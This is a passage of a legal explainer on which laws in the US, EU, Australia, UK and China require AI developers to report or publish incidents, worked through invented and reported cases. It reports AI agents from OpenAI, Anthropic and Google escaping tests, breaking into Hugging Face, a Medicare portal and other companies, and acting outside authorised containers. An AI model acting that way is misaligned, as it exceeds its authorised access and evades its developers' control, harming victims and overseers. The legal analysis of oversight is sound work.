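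One could reasonably reply that the deception category concerns risk, so the absence of injuries does not settle the matter. The law's list of ways a catastrophe could happen includes a model carrying out a cyberattack without human oversight and a model evading its developer's control, and OpenAI's agents arguably did both. However, the law does not specify how much a risk must increase for the increase to be material. A cautious lawyer would probably advise reporting the breach, but a company that did not report it would have a respectable defence.

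Arnold and Llerena object to the design of the test as well as its result. A developer often can't know whether a model was being deceptive, or what an incident implies about catastrophic risk, until someone has investigated. The law requires a report only if those findings have been made, although one purpose of a report is to produce them.

Assuming the breach qualified, California's deadline would have been 4 August if OpenAI discovered it on 20 July, or 20 July if the warning of 5 July counted as discovery. New York and Illinois will allow 72 hours, which would have ended on 23 July if counted from 20 July. OpenAI's first account, published on 21 July, contained more than the law would have required. A clear duty to report under any of these laws would have added little to what the public learned that month and would not have revealed the earlier warnings.

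### The test applied to a theft of weights

Suppose the theft from Northmere, the invented company whose contractor lost an access key, happens in March 2027. All three laws are in force by then, and Northmere used enough computing power on its newest model to count as a frontier developer. The logs show that someone probably copied the weights. Northmere knows of no injury.

The theft is exfiltration of model weights, but that category requires death or bodily injury, and the theft has resulted in neither. No catastrophic harm has occurred. Northmere has arguably lost control of its model, since it cannot switch off the thief's copy, but loss of control also requires an injury. The deception category does not fit because the thief, not the model, deceived Northmere. Northmere therefore has no duty to report the theft in any of the three states, and the six pages it gave its regulator would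 have been voluntary.

In November, criminals use the stolen model to disable a hospital's computers, and a patient is injured because treatment is delayed. The theft has now arguably resulted in bodily injury. Under California's law, Northmere has 15 days to report this after discovering it. In New York and Illinois, it has 72 hours from when it has enough facts to believe that this has happened. But Northmere cannot see what happens on the criminals' machines, so these deadlines may never start unless an investigator identifies the model and tells the company. If they do start, Northmere's report will reach the state eight months after the theft, too late for a warning to help the hospital.

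Northmere may still have made a promise that the state can enforce. SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to publish a safety framework that covers, among other things, how it protects unreleased weights and responds to critical safety incidents. Kodama and Chen point out that the developer's commitments in this framework are legally binding. If Northmere promised in its framework to publish an account of any theft of weights, California's attorney general can sue it for not doing so. The same will be true in New York from January 2027 and in Illinois from 2028. Anyone investigating an incident should therefore read the developer's framework, including the version in force when the incident occurred. However, the promises may be vague, since developers' lawyers know they are enforceable and have good reason to word them that way.

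The state laws also restrict what Northmere can tell the public. A frontier developer breaks them if it tells people something materially untrue or misleading about the catastrophic risks its models pose, or about how it manages those risks, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. If Northmere announced after the theft that its most dangerous model was safely under its control, it could violate these laws, so saying nothing is much safer for the company.

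Large developers must also send the state summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months. An incident such as the Hugging Face breach might appear in a summary even if it was not reportable by itself. These summaries are also confidential reports to a regulator, and the developer decides what its assessment covers.

### When a listed company has to tell investors

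No federal law deals specifically with incident reports from AI developers, according to a Reuters explainer carried by CNA in September 2026. Laws that apply to businesses generally may still cover an incident. The most useful one for an outsider comes from the securities regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Its rule requires a public company to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of determining that the incident is material to investors. The disclosure must describe the incident's nature, scope and timing, and its likely effect on the company and its finances.

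The company files this disclosure with the SEC, which publishes it online. The rule is much more useful than the state AI laws for a theft of weights because it doesn't require anyone to be injured. An incident is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. The theft of a leading model could easily meet that standard at a company whose value depends on having better models than its rivals.

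If Northmere were listed and its executives decided on Friday that the theft its security team noticed on Tuesday was material, the company would have to file by the following Thursday. The four business days run from the executives' decision, which they must make without unreasonable delay after discovery. Investors would learn that someone had probably taken the weights and what this might cost the company. The filing would not have to explain that the contractor's keys never expired, so another developer using the same contractor could read it without learning that it faced the same risk.

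The four-day rule already applies to Meta and to Google's parent company, Alphabet, because they are public. Anthropic filed a registration document, Form S-1, for a planned share offering in the autumn of 2026, according to a photo caption in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). The rule begins to apply to a company when its registration takes effect, normally just before trading starts, not when it files the form. It will apply to OpenAI once a registration of its own takes effect. Before then, a company preparing to list can be sued if its prospectus omits material facts, so it may have to disclose a serious earlier incident there, though without a four-day deadline.

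The SEC rule is much less useful when a developer's agent enters someone else's systems, because it defines a cybersecurity incident as an unauthorised event that endangers the company's own systems or the information in them. When Google's Gemini broke into three companies during a test in May, Google's parent was already subject to the rule, but the systems belonged to other companies. Any of the three that was publicly listed would have had to disclose the break-in if it was material to that company, but a small intrusion into a large company is rarely material.

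### When personal data or critical infrastructure is involved

All 50 states require companies, including AI developers, to notify people when a breach exposes certain kinds of personal information, and some also require them to notify a regulator. There is no comprehensive federal equivalent, but separate federal laws cover industries such as healthcare and finance.

Whether a company must send a notice depends on the state and on what information the intruder obtained. Names, email addresses and telephone numbers are often not enough. In California, for example, an email address counts when the intruder also obtains a password or security answer that would open the account. Northmere's letters to its 40,000 customers, which concerned only names and email addresses, may therefore have been voluntary in many states. After Cathedral's intrusion into Anthropic, customers' contact details and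 basic account records might not have triggered a notice, but an employee's Social Security number in the personnel systems would have triggered one in almost every state.

Data breach laws sometimes lead to a public notice. A company that has to notify more than 500 Californians of a breach must send a sample of the notice to the state's attorney general, who posts such notices online. The posted notice may be the earliest public sign of an intrusion, but like Northmere's notification, it need not mention stolen weights.

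Congress passed a wider federal reporting law, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), in 2022. It will require covered organisations to report a substantial cyber incident to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) within 72 hours of reasonably believing it has occurred, and a ransom payment within 24 hours. These duties begin only when CISA's final rule takes effect. CISA published a proposed rule in April 2024 and later moved its target for the final rule to May 2026. Before relying on CIRCIA, readers should check the Federal Register, the government's official journal of rules, to confirm that a final rule is in effect.

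The final rule will also determine which AI developers CIRCIA covers. The 2024 proposal would have covered most organisations in 16 critical infrastructure sectors, including information technology, that are too large to count as small businesses. It did not list AI developers as a separate group. Under that wording, a large AI developer would probably be covered, and would probably have to report a substantial loss of confidentiality, such as a theft of weights, even if it caused no injury. That would fill the largest gap in the state AI laws for the government but not for the public, because the reports would be confidential. The duty to report would fall on the organisation that suffered the incident, so if a developer's agent broke into a power company, CIRCIA would require the report from the power company.

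### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence", or SI, is now the administration's official term for all artificial intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the text. The accord's four layers are internal controls on models, a team that checks whether the controls work, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives reports from the others.

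The accord would therefore create more written accounts of what goes wrong inside AI companies, but their main readers would be the companies' own directors. None of its four layers requires companies to tell victims, the government or the public about an incident. PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House's Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached* notes that the accord also doesn't require companies to publish their audit results.

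Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, by a former official who negotiated binding national security agreements with companies, explains why the accord has no legal force. The companies state that they "believe" each "should" adopt the four layers. A government lawyer would strike both words from an enforceable agreement because nobody can prove that a company has broken a commitment worded that way. The text does end by saying that the companies are committed to the measures, and if one of them never appointed an auditor, the Federal Trade Commission could perhaps accuse it of deceiving consumers. The case would be difficult, and winning it would not produce an incident report.

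### The statement that disclosure is "not optional"

The administration used much stronger language ten days later, on 9 October, after Anthropic's disclosure about the visa applications. The Super Intelligence Force, which Trump had announced on 4 October to coordinate federal policy on AI, issued a statement requiring companies to "immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and to repair any harm. The Force said this process "is not optional" and called it "a critical national security obligation". Curi and colleagues reproduce the statement in full.

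The statement covers all three kinds of disclosure, some more clearly than others. The Force told Anthropic that it expected full transparency towards the affected organisations and the public, which amounts to notification and publication. It told companies in general to disclose and report incidents immediately, but did not clearly require them to inform the public. This general instruction does not define an incident, and its only deadline is "immediately".

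The statement has very little legal basis. A federal agency needs authority from a statute, or a rule made under one, to impose a new reporting duty on private companies, and the statement cites neither. It refers instead to a memorandum of understanding with the leading developers. If this means the accord of 29 September, the Force was relying on a voluntary document whose four layers do not include telling anyone outside the company about incidents. Curi and colleagues also note that the Force did not explain how it would enforce the demand or penalise a company that ignored it.

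Companies may comply anyway, because the leaders of the Force include the chair of the Federal Trade Commission and a senior Pentagon official, and few AI developers would want to antagonise either. Anthropic published its report on the evening of the statement, although it may already have been planning to do so. Outsiders can use the statement to apply political pressure, for example when a journalist or a member of Congress asks why a company has not met the government's stated expectations, but it gives them no grounds to sue.

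### What changed between October and December

According to Hoefer, the Force at its first formal meeting asked Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, to design a process for developers to report breaches, hacks and other incidents to federal officials. The process would produce regulator reports.

On 16 October, NIST, CISA and the National Security Agency published ten voluntary practices, including reporting, for handling incidents while training and testing AI agents. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026) explains their definition of an "SI control incident", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break its operator's rules or security controls. The definition does not require injury, deception or catastrophic risk, so it would cover the Hugging Face breach. It would not cover a person stealing weights,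 because the agencies treat an attack on a developer's systems as an ordinary cybersecurity incident.

Michael said on 4 November that within a week or two the government would publish a list of all the laws that apply to American AI developers, according to The Straits Times' *US Pentagon chief tech officer says government will detail laws*. Such a list would help people find existing duties but would not create new ones. The Justice Department's guidance of 3 December does not create a reporting duty either. STL.News' *DOJ AI Compliance Guidance Targets Corporate Risk* (2026) describes it as advice to prosecutors on judging a company's compliance programme, with an emphasis on limits to what automated systems may do, monitoring and independent testing.

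California has also begun to consider further legislation. On 18 November, the state published recommendations that include continuing oversight of developers and powers to respond to emergencies (Varona, 2026, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*). Like the bills before Congress, these are proposals. Separately, SB 53 requires a state department to recommend updates to some of the law's definitions by 1 January 2027 and each year after. The review covers which models and developers the law applies to, but not the definition of a critical safety incident.

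All three states can accept compliance with a federal standard in place of their own incident-reporting rules, if the federal standard is at least substantially equivalent. Even a guidance document can qualify. If Michael's process meets the conditions, a developer might report to the federal government and no longer file separately in California. New York would still require a copy of each report, and Illinois would accept the federal standard only if that standard also required independent audits. New York would keep its copy confidential, and the federal rules would determine whether anyone else could read the report.

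## Checking whether European Union, Australian, British or Chinese rules require a report

European Union law goes further than American law. It can require an AI developer to report stolen model weights before the theft has hurt anyone, and it lets some national authorities make a company tell the public about an incident. These powers are in different laws, and the law written for AI models provides only for reports to regulators. Australia, Britain and China rely mostly on general rules about cybersecurity and personal data.

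| Rule | Who receives the report | First deadline | Power to make the company inform the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55, with its code of practice | The European Commission's AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach | No specific power |
| EU cybersecurity directive (NIS2) | A national authority or incident response team | 24 hours | Yes |
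| EU data protection regulation (GDPR) | A national data protection authority | 72 hours | Only to notify the people affected |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | A national incident response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency | 24 hours | Yes |
| Australia's Privacy Act | The information commissioner | As soon as practicable, after up to 30 days to assess a suspected breach | Only to notify the people affected, if necessary by a public statement |
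| Australia's critical infrastructure law | The Australian Signals Directorate | 12 hours for the most serious incidents | No specific power |
| UK data protection law | The Information Commissioner | 72 hours | Only to notify the people affected |
| UK network security regulations | The Information Commissioner, for digital services | 72 hours | Yes |
| China's incident reporting measures | The provincial internet regulator, for most companies | 4 hours | No specific power |

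### The AI Act's definition of a serious incident

Article 55 of the AI Act applies to providers of general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk", which means models powerful enough to cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws. There is no revenue test. The Act covers a Californian developer that puts such a model on the European market.

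Providers must track, document and report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", in the wording quoted by act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. DLA Piper (2025) quotes the definition of a serious incident, which is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of these outcomes:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
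- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- an infringement of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

This definition is vaguer and much broader than the American definition of a critical safety incident. DLA Piper notes industry complaints that the Act leaves many terms undefined. But like most of the American definition, this one depends on harm that has already happened, and it does not list the theft of a model's weights.

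### The code of practice and its deadlines

Article 55 sets no deadline in days. The deadlines come from a voluntary code that independent experts drafted to help developers comply with the Act. Its safety and security chapter, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), applies to developers that have signed it. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. Google and Mistral also signed in 2025, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

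| What the model's involvement led to | Initial report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including exfiltration of model weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

The reporting period starts when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among its agents' files on 20 July 2026, so if the five-day deadline applied, the report was due by 25 July.

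The initial report has to give the dates of the incident, the harm, the victims, the chain of events, the model involved and the developer's response. If the developer doesn't yet know any of these, it has to note that in the report. It then has to update the report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The final report adds a root cause analysis and any related patterns the developer has noticed, such as near misses. Such a report would be close to a full post-incident report and would contain far more than the American state laws require.

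Suppose Northmere, the invented company with the stolen access key, has signed the Code and sells its newest model in Europe. Its security team noticed the transfer of the weights on a Tuesday, so the initial report would be due by Sunday. The final report would probably have to mention that the contractor's keys never expired, because the root-cause analysis includes failures of the developer's safeguards. Northmere could also close the case while the thief still had the model, because an incident counts as resolved once the developer has repaired the harm, "if possible", and dealt with the remaining risk.

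One weakness of this route is that the deadlines apply when the involvement of the developer's model led to the breach, which fits a misbehaving agent better than a stolen model. The glossary makes the intention clearer by defining exfiltration to include the removal of weights by any unauthorised actor, so theft by a human should count.

The other weakness, which is harder to rebut, is that the glossary also gives precedence to the Act's definition of any term the Act defines. The Act defines "serious incident", and a theft that has not yet harmed anyone may not meet that definition. If it doesn't, the five-day deadline doesn't apply. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* lists the criteria for reporting serious incidents among the questions that the code leaves unanswered.

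A credential compromise has no category of its own, so it would count only if it was part of a serious cybersecurity breach that also involved the model.

### Whether the Hugging Face breach was reportable

Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* that OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face was reportable under the AI Act, but that future incidents may not be. Fischer and Presta, who cite their article, are more doubtful because the breach arguably led to none of the outcomes in the definition of a serious incident.

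One could argue that OpenAI had to report because the facts fit one of the four outcomes. The agents reached internal datasets and credentials, and a court might treat the damage to Hugging Face's systems as serious harm to property. Data protection is a fundamental right in the EU, so a breach that exposed personal data might qualify if it also involved an infringement of data protection law. But neither argument would work if an agent broke into a company and only copied a set of test answers. The duty to report would therefore depend on what the agent happened to find, even if the developer's controls had failed in the same way.

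The other argument relies on the Commission's guidance that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches. As Fischer and Presta point out, this guidance is not binding. It shows how the Commission reads the Act when enforcing it, but the Commission can't add an outcome to a definition that the EU's legislators adopted, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the definition means. A developer that ignores the guidance still risks losing to its regulator in court. Most would probably report, especially since, according to act legal, the Commission does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing.

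GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* proposes making near misses reportable, along with incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use, so that reporting would no longer depend on outcomes. According to the paper, Californian officials decided that the Hugging Face breach fell below their state's threshold. The EU's rules therefore at least provide an argument for a mandatory report on this breach, while California's did not lead to one.

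### The exemption for research and testing

OpenAI's agents were taking a test when they broke into Hugging Face, and the AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, thinks this exclusion covers the break-in. He told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing, and that its drafters never envisaged agents escaping from tests. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reproduces his remarks.

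A Commission official, however, told Euronews that the Commission will not enforce the Act during the testing phase, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the incident affected customers in the EU. Boursorama's *L'Europe peut-elle vraiment protéger ses citoyens des dérives de l'IA?* (2026) reports that Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, has said much the same on the record.

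Scannell's reading has unexpected support from Brando Benifei, one of the Act's main architects in the European Parliament. Boursorama reports that Benifei and three other members complained that the Act does not cover research, development or testing, which leaves Europeans unprotected against dangerous experiments. They want to close this gap. Politicians' later remarks do not bind a court, but the complaint is awkward for the Commission, which denies that the gap exists.

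The Commission's best argument is probably in Article 55, which requires providers to assess and reduce risks from developing a model as well as from selling it. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, from 4 December 2026, reports that officials may treat the incidents as failures of risk assessment during internal research. Signatories to the Code also commit to reporting serious incidents "along the entire model lifecycle". That commitment is useful evidence of what OpenAI and Anthropic thought they were agreeing to, but a voluntary code can't extend the Act's scope.

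The exemption is also harder to rely on for a model that the developer was already selling at the time of the test, because it covers activity before a model goes on the market. It is a much better defence for one of the two models in OpenAI's test, which was an unreleased research model.

Even on the Commission's reading, the Act would not cover OpenAI's breach of the Australian Medicare portal unless the breach also had effects in Europe.

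### What the AI Office did with OpenAI's disclosure

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach to the European Commission. Commission officials said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had both told them about their incidents before making them public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. OpenAI published its first account on 21 July, so it must have notified the Commission within a day or so of discovering that Hugging Face was the victim.

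The AI Office could do little with the information at first, because its power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models started only on 2 August. It sent its first formal requests for information later that month. One set concerned security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models in use. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that the Office sent these requests to providers of the most advanced models and asked whether the models run in environments they cannot break out of.

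In October, the office asked for more detail about the incidents themselves. It had found the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered insufficient, Bot Mutiny reports, citing Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, which ones had affected European companies, and how the two developers had changed their risk assessments since. It received their replies on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026).

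The Commission had not opened a formal investigation by 4 December, although several articles from October and November, including those by Punto Informatico and Fischer and Presta, state that it had opened an investigation. On that day, Bloomberg quoted a spokesperson as saying that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that formal proceedings could begin in December or be delayed until January.

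Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that each request for information must state its legal basis, set a deadline and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can evaluate the model. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes the request as the first of three escalating powers. The AI Office can therefore obtain a much fuller account than OpenAI chose to publish, but it must keep confidential business information secret.

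Article 55 does not require the developer or the AI Office to publish an incident report. GovAI adds that the EU's rules do not require an independent investigation or make developers routinely share what they learn with one another.

The Code may make a little information public indirectly. Serious incidents and near misses can oblige a developer to update its model report, a document about the model's risks that it gives to the AI Office. Signatories also commit to publishing summaries of these reports and their updates where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. A reader who compares the old and new summaries might notice that something has happened. However, the summaries need only contain high-level descriptions, and the developer can remove sensitive commercial information.

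Outsiders have limited ways to prompt the AI Office to act. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) explains that the public complaints tool does not cover the duties of general-purpose model providers, which include incident reporting. A company that has built an AI system on a developer's model can complain that the developer has broken those duties. An employee or contractor with inside knowledge can use an anonymous whistleblower channel, but a journalist or a worried customer can do neither.

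### Other EU laws that can reach an AI developer

The NIS2 directive is a more promising route to publication. It sets cybersecurity duties for medium and large organisations in listed sectors, and each member state implements it through national law. The listed sectors include cloud computing and data centre providers, but not AI developers as such. Google and Microsoft clearly provide cloud services. A developer that only sells access to its models over the internet arguably does too, because cloud computing under the directive includes software that customers use remotely.

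An EU implementing regulation treats an incident at a cloud provider as significant if it has caused, or could cause, the exfiltration of the provider's trade secrets. Model weights that a developer has kept secret are very likely trade secrets. If Northmere counts as a cloud provider, it would have to report the theft even though nobody was injured. It would have to send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and normally a final report a month after that. It would send these to the national authority or incident response team of the member state that supervises it.

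That authority or team can then inform the public about the incident or require the company to do so. It must consult the company first, and one of these conditions must apply:

- the public needs to know so that people can prevent a significant incident or deal with one that is still going on
- disclosure is in the public interest for some other reason

A theft of model weights fits the first condition well, because a warning would let potential victims take precautions. But the directive refers to informing the public about the incident, not to publishing the company's final report. An authority could therefore order a short warning, but a company could resist an order to publish the full report. Outsiders can ask the authority to act, and should explain why the public needs the information, but the directive does not require it to agree.

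Under the GDPR, a company must report a personal data breach to its data protection authority within 72 hours unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. It must also tell the people affected if the risk to them is high. Names and email addresses are personal data in the EU, so Northmere would probably have to report the copying of its customers' details. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending the deadline to 96 hours and ending the requirement to report lower-risk breaches, so these rules may have changed.

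The Cyber Resilience Act covers companies that make software and connected devices. Since 11 September 2026, they have had to report severe incidents that affect the security of their products, with a first warning due within 24 hours. An AI developer could fall under this law if it offers a downloadable coding tool, for instance, but a model that customers reach only through a website is much less likely to be covered. If a thief stole the coding tool's signing key and could use it to distribute a malicious update, the developer would have to report the theft and warn the tool's users. The national incident response team can also make the developer inform the public, on conditions similar to those in NIS2.

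These three laws are less useful when a developer's agent enters someone else's systems, because the organisation that runs those systems then usually has the duty to report, as it does under American law. Hugging Face might have had to report the July breach under NIS2 or the GDPR, but any duty OpenAI had came from the AI Act.

### Australia

Australian law also puts most reporting duties on the victim. Under the Privacy Act, an organisation must notify the information commissioner and the people affected when a breach of personal information is likely to cause serious harm. If contacting those people isn't practicable, it must publish a statement on its website. The critical infrastructure law requires operators of important systems to report cyber incidents to the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence agency. They must report within 12 hours if the impact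 is significant and within 72 hours if it is smaller.

Neither law clearly required OpenAI to tell anyone about the Medicare breach, because OpenAI did not operate the portal and found no evidence that its agent had reached medical records. Its delay probably did not break an Australian reporting deadline, though it may have been irresponsible.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic told an Australian parliamentary hearing that they would welcome reporting laws. Their support makes a bill easier to pass, but they could still oppose a short deadline or compulsory publication. Anyone with an Australian case can check the federal parliament's register for bills introduced since then.

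Australia has an unusual way to get a public report without a new law. Under the Cyber Security Act 2024, a Cyber Incident Review Board can examine a serious incident after the immediate response has ended. The board does not assign blame. It can require documents from the organisations involved, and it publishes its findings with sensitive information removed. An affected organisation, the responsible minister or the national cyber security coordinator can ask for a review.

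An incident can qualify for review if it involved novel technology that Australia could learn from, or if it is of serious concern to the public. The Medicare breach arguably meets both conditions, so Services Australia could ask the board to review it. The minister would still have to approve the terms of the review, and the board might struggle to obtain records that OpenAI keeps in the United States.

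### United Kingdom

British data protection law closely follows the GDPR. A company must report a personal data breach to the Information Commissioner within 72 hours, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. It must also notify the people affected if the risk to them is high. The Commissioner can order a company to notify them and can demand information during an investigation. This law would not apply if an intruder took only model weights.

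The Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018 cover cloud providers, online marketplaces and search engines, apart from the smallest. These companies must report incidents that substantially affect their services. The Commissioner can inform the public about such an incident or direct the provider to do so. Britain took this power from the EU directive that preceded NIS2. The theft of model weights does not fit the current test well, because a thief can copy a model without interrupting the service.

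The government introduced the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in November 2025 to update these regulations. The bill would extend them to data centres and to companies that manage other organisations' IT systems. It would also require companies to report incidents that could have a significant impact, even if they have not had one yet. Companies would have to send their regulator and the government's cyber security experts an initial notice within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72 hours. Some would also have to warn their customers.

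The bill's reporting duties would apply only to AI developers that fit one of the regulated categories. Even if Parliament passes the bill, the duties won't apply until ministers bring them into force. Before relying on the bill, readers should check whether it has become law and whether those duties have started.

### China

China has the shortest deadlines. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, has applied its measures on reporting cybersecurity incidents since 1 November 2025. They cover anyone who runs a network in China or provides services over one, which includes Chinese AI services but not American models not offered there. Most companies have four hours to report to the regulator's provincial office, while operators of critical information infrastructure have one hour to report.

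The duty applies to incidents that are at least "relatively major", the second-lowest of four severity levels. An incident reaches that level if, for example, it exposes the personal information of a million people or causes a direct loss of five million yuan (about $700,000). The measures do not mention model weights. The theft of a leading model would surely cost its developer more than five million yuan, but the developer could argue that the loss was not direct.

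Within 30 days of dealing with the incident, the company must send the regulator a further report on the causes, the harm, the response, who was responsible and the lessons learned. The law thus requires a post-incident report in almost exactly the sense used here, but the report goes to the government, not the public.

Chinese authorities can issue public warnings. Companies have less freedom, because the Cybersecurity Law requires anyone who publishes information about attacks or system weaknesses to follow state rules. A Chinese developer might therefore need to ask the authorities before publishing a detailed account of a breach.

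## Who can force publication when no reporting law applies

Suppose no reporting law covers the theft of model weights from Northmere, the invented AI company. Northmere will still have logs, emails and probably a report from the investigators it hired. Several outside parties could obtain those documents, but most would have to keep them confidential.

### Courts

In an American lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other before trial, a process called discovery. If Northmere's customers sued over their stolen contact details, they could ask for the investigators' report, and a judge could order Northmere to hand it over. A company that defies such an order can face fines or lose the case.

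Northmere would probably object that the report is privileged. Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between a company and its lawyers about legal advice. The work-product doctrine protects documents a company prepares because it faces or expects a lawsuit. Companies often have their law firm hire the investigators so they can claim these protections.

Capital One, a bank, tried this after discovering an intruder in its systems on 19 July 2019. Its law firm signed an agreement with Mandiant, an investigation firm already under contract to do the same kind of work for the bank. Customers sued and asked for Mandiant's report. In May 2020 a magistrate judge ordered the bank to hand it over, and a district judge upheld the order (*District Court Affirms Need to Turn Over Data Breach Report*). One reason, according to Hogan Lovells' *Cyber investigations and privilege*,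 was that Mandiant would have done much the same work even if nobody had expected a lawsuit. The bank had also given the report to many employees outside its legal department, to auditors and to regulators (Sullivan & Cromwell, *Federal Court Compels the Production of Cybersecurity Firm's Incident Response Report*, 2020).

The law firm Clark Hill argued that it had run two investigations after hackers stole a client's files, one to keep its business running and another to help its lawyers. In January 2021, a federal court in Washington ordered it to produce the lawyers' report anyway. The court saw little evidence of two separate investigations, according to the law firm Akin Gump. The convenience store chain Rutter's lost a similar dispute in Pennsylvania that July. Its representative had testified that the investigators' job was to find out whether a breach had happened, and the judge reasoned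 that a company is not yet preparing for a lawsuit at that stage.

A court could apply the same reasoning to a report on how a thief reached a model's weights, because the developer would need to know the answer whether or not anyone sued. But a careful developer could still keep some reports private. Capital One did not have to hand over a second analysis, by the accountants PwC, because its general counsel had hired PwC separately for legal advice. Other courts can also disagree with these rulings. Hogan Lovells cites a more flexible 2017 decision, in which a federal court in California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, protected Mandiant's report on a breach at Experian.

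Stark (2020), a former securities official, calls the Capital One ruling part of a "disturbing trend" of judges questioning the confidentiality of breach reports. Schwarcz and colleagues found that lawyers try to protect privilege by telling investigators to leave out recommendations and by restricting who in the company sees the findings. Discovery can therefore give outsiders access to a report but also make it less useful.

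Obtaining a report in discovery does not make it public either. Judges routinely issue protective orders that let the other side use confidential documents only for the lawsuit. The customers' lawyers and experts could read Northmere's report, but a judge could punish them for giving it to a newspaper, and they would normally have to return or destroy it when the case ended. In *Seattle Times v. Rhinehart* (1984), the US Supreme Court held that such an order can stop even a newspaper from publishing what it obtained in discovery.

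The public has a better chance of seeing the report if someone uses it in court. American law presumes that people may see the documents on which a court bases its decisions. Northmere would have to give the judge good reasons to seal the report, and a journalist could ask the judge to unseal it. In Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, testimony by the company's former chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, became public in 2025 after lawyers filed it with the court. But breach cases usually settle before trial, as Capital One's did when it agreed to pay $190 million to end its customers' suit.

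Judges have already ordered discovery from AI developers. In January 2025, a federal judge in California ordered OpenAI to give a complete training dataset to the plaintiffs in an intellectual property case, according to Debevoise's *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up* (2025). AI companies commonly object that such orders would reveal trade secrets, but a judge may still order disclosure.

A person who wants an incident report still needs grounds to sue. Hugging Face probably had the best case against OpenAI over the July 2026 break-in, but indicated it would not take legal action. California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026) reports that a non-profit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, sued instead. The non-profit wants a court order to stop OpenAI's technology from entering other people's computers without permission.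 OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

The group says that, to its knowledge, no AI agent has hacked it. This weakens its suit, because California's unfair competition law requires a private plaintiff to have lost money or property. The state's supreme court held in 2023 that an organisation can sometimes meet this requirement by showing it spent resources responding to the unlawful conduct. If the suit survives OpenAI's objections, the group could seek the agents' logs through discovery, probably under a protective order.

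### Legislatures

A committee of the US Congress can subpoena documents and witnesses and publish what it receives. Committees have traditionally decided for themselves whether to accept a claim of attorney-client privilege. If a company refuses to comply, the full House or Senate can vote to hold it in contempt, which may lead to a prosecution or a civil lawsuit. Enforcement can be slow, and a subpoena from the House expires when a new Congress begins.

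Individual members of Congress can only ask companies for information. Even the Speaker of the House cannot issue a subpoena alone, because that power belongs to committees, as Gizmodo's *House Democrats Want Tech CEOs to Testify Under Oath* explains. On 10 August 2026, Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, led dozens of members in asking OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about their agents' break-ins, including the logs. Both companies replied, but neither released the logs, according to the Office of Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026). Anthropic also did not say how often in the past year a model it used internally had acted outside its authorised container.

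Casar (2026) complained in a follow-up letter that OpenAI had pointed to already public material, such as a conference presentation and a blog post, and to outside reviews by the non-profits METR and Redwood Research. The request still achieved something, because his office posted both companies' replies online. In his view, OpenAI's reply revealed significant security errors.

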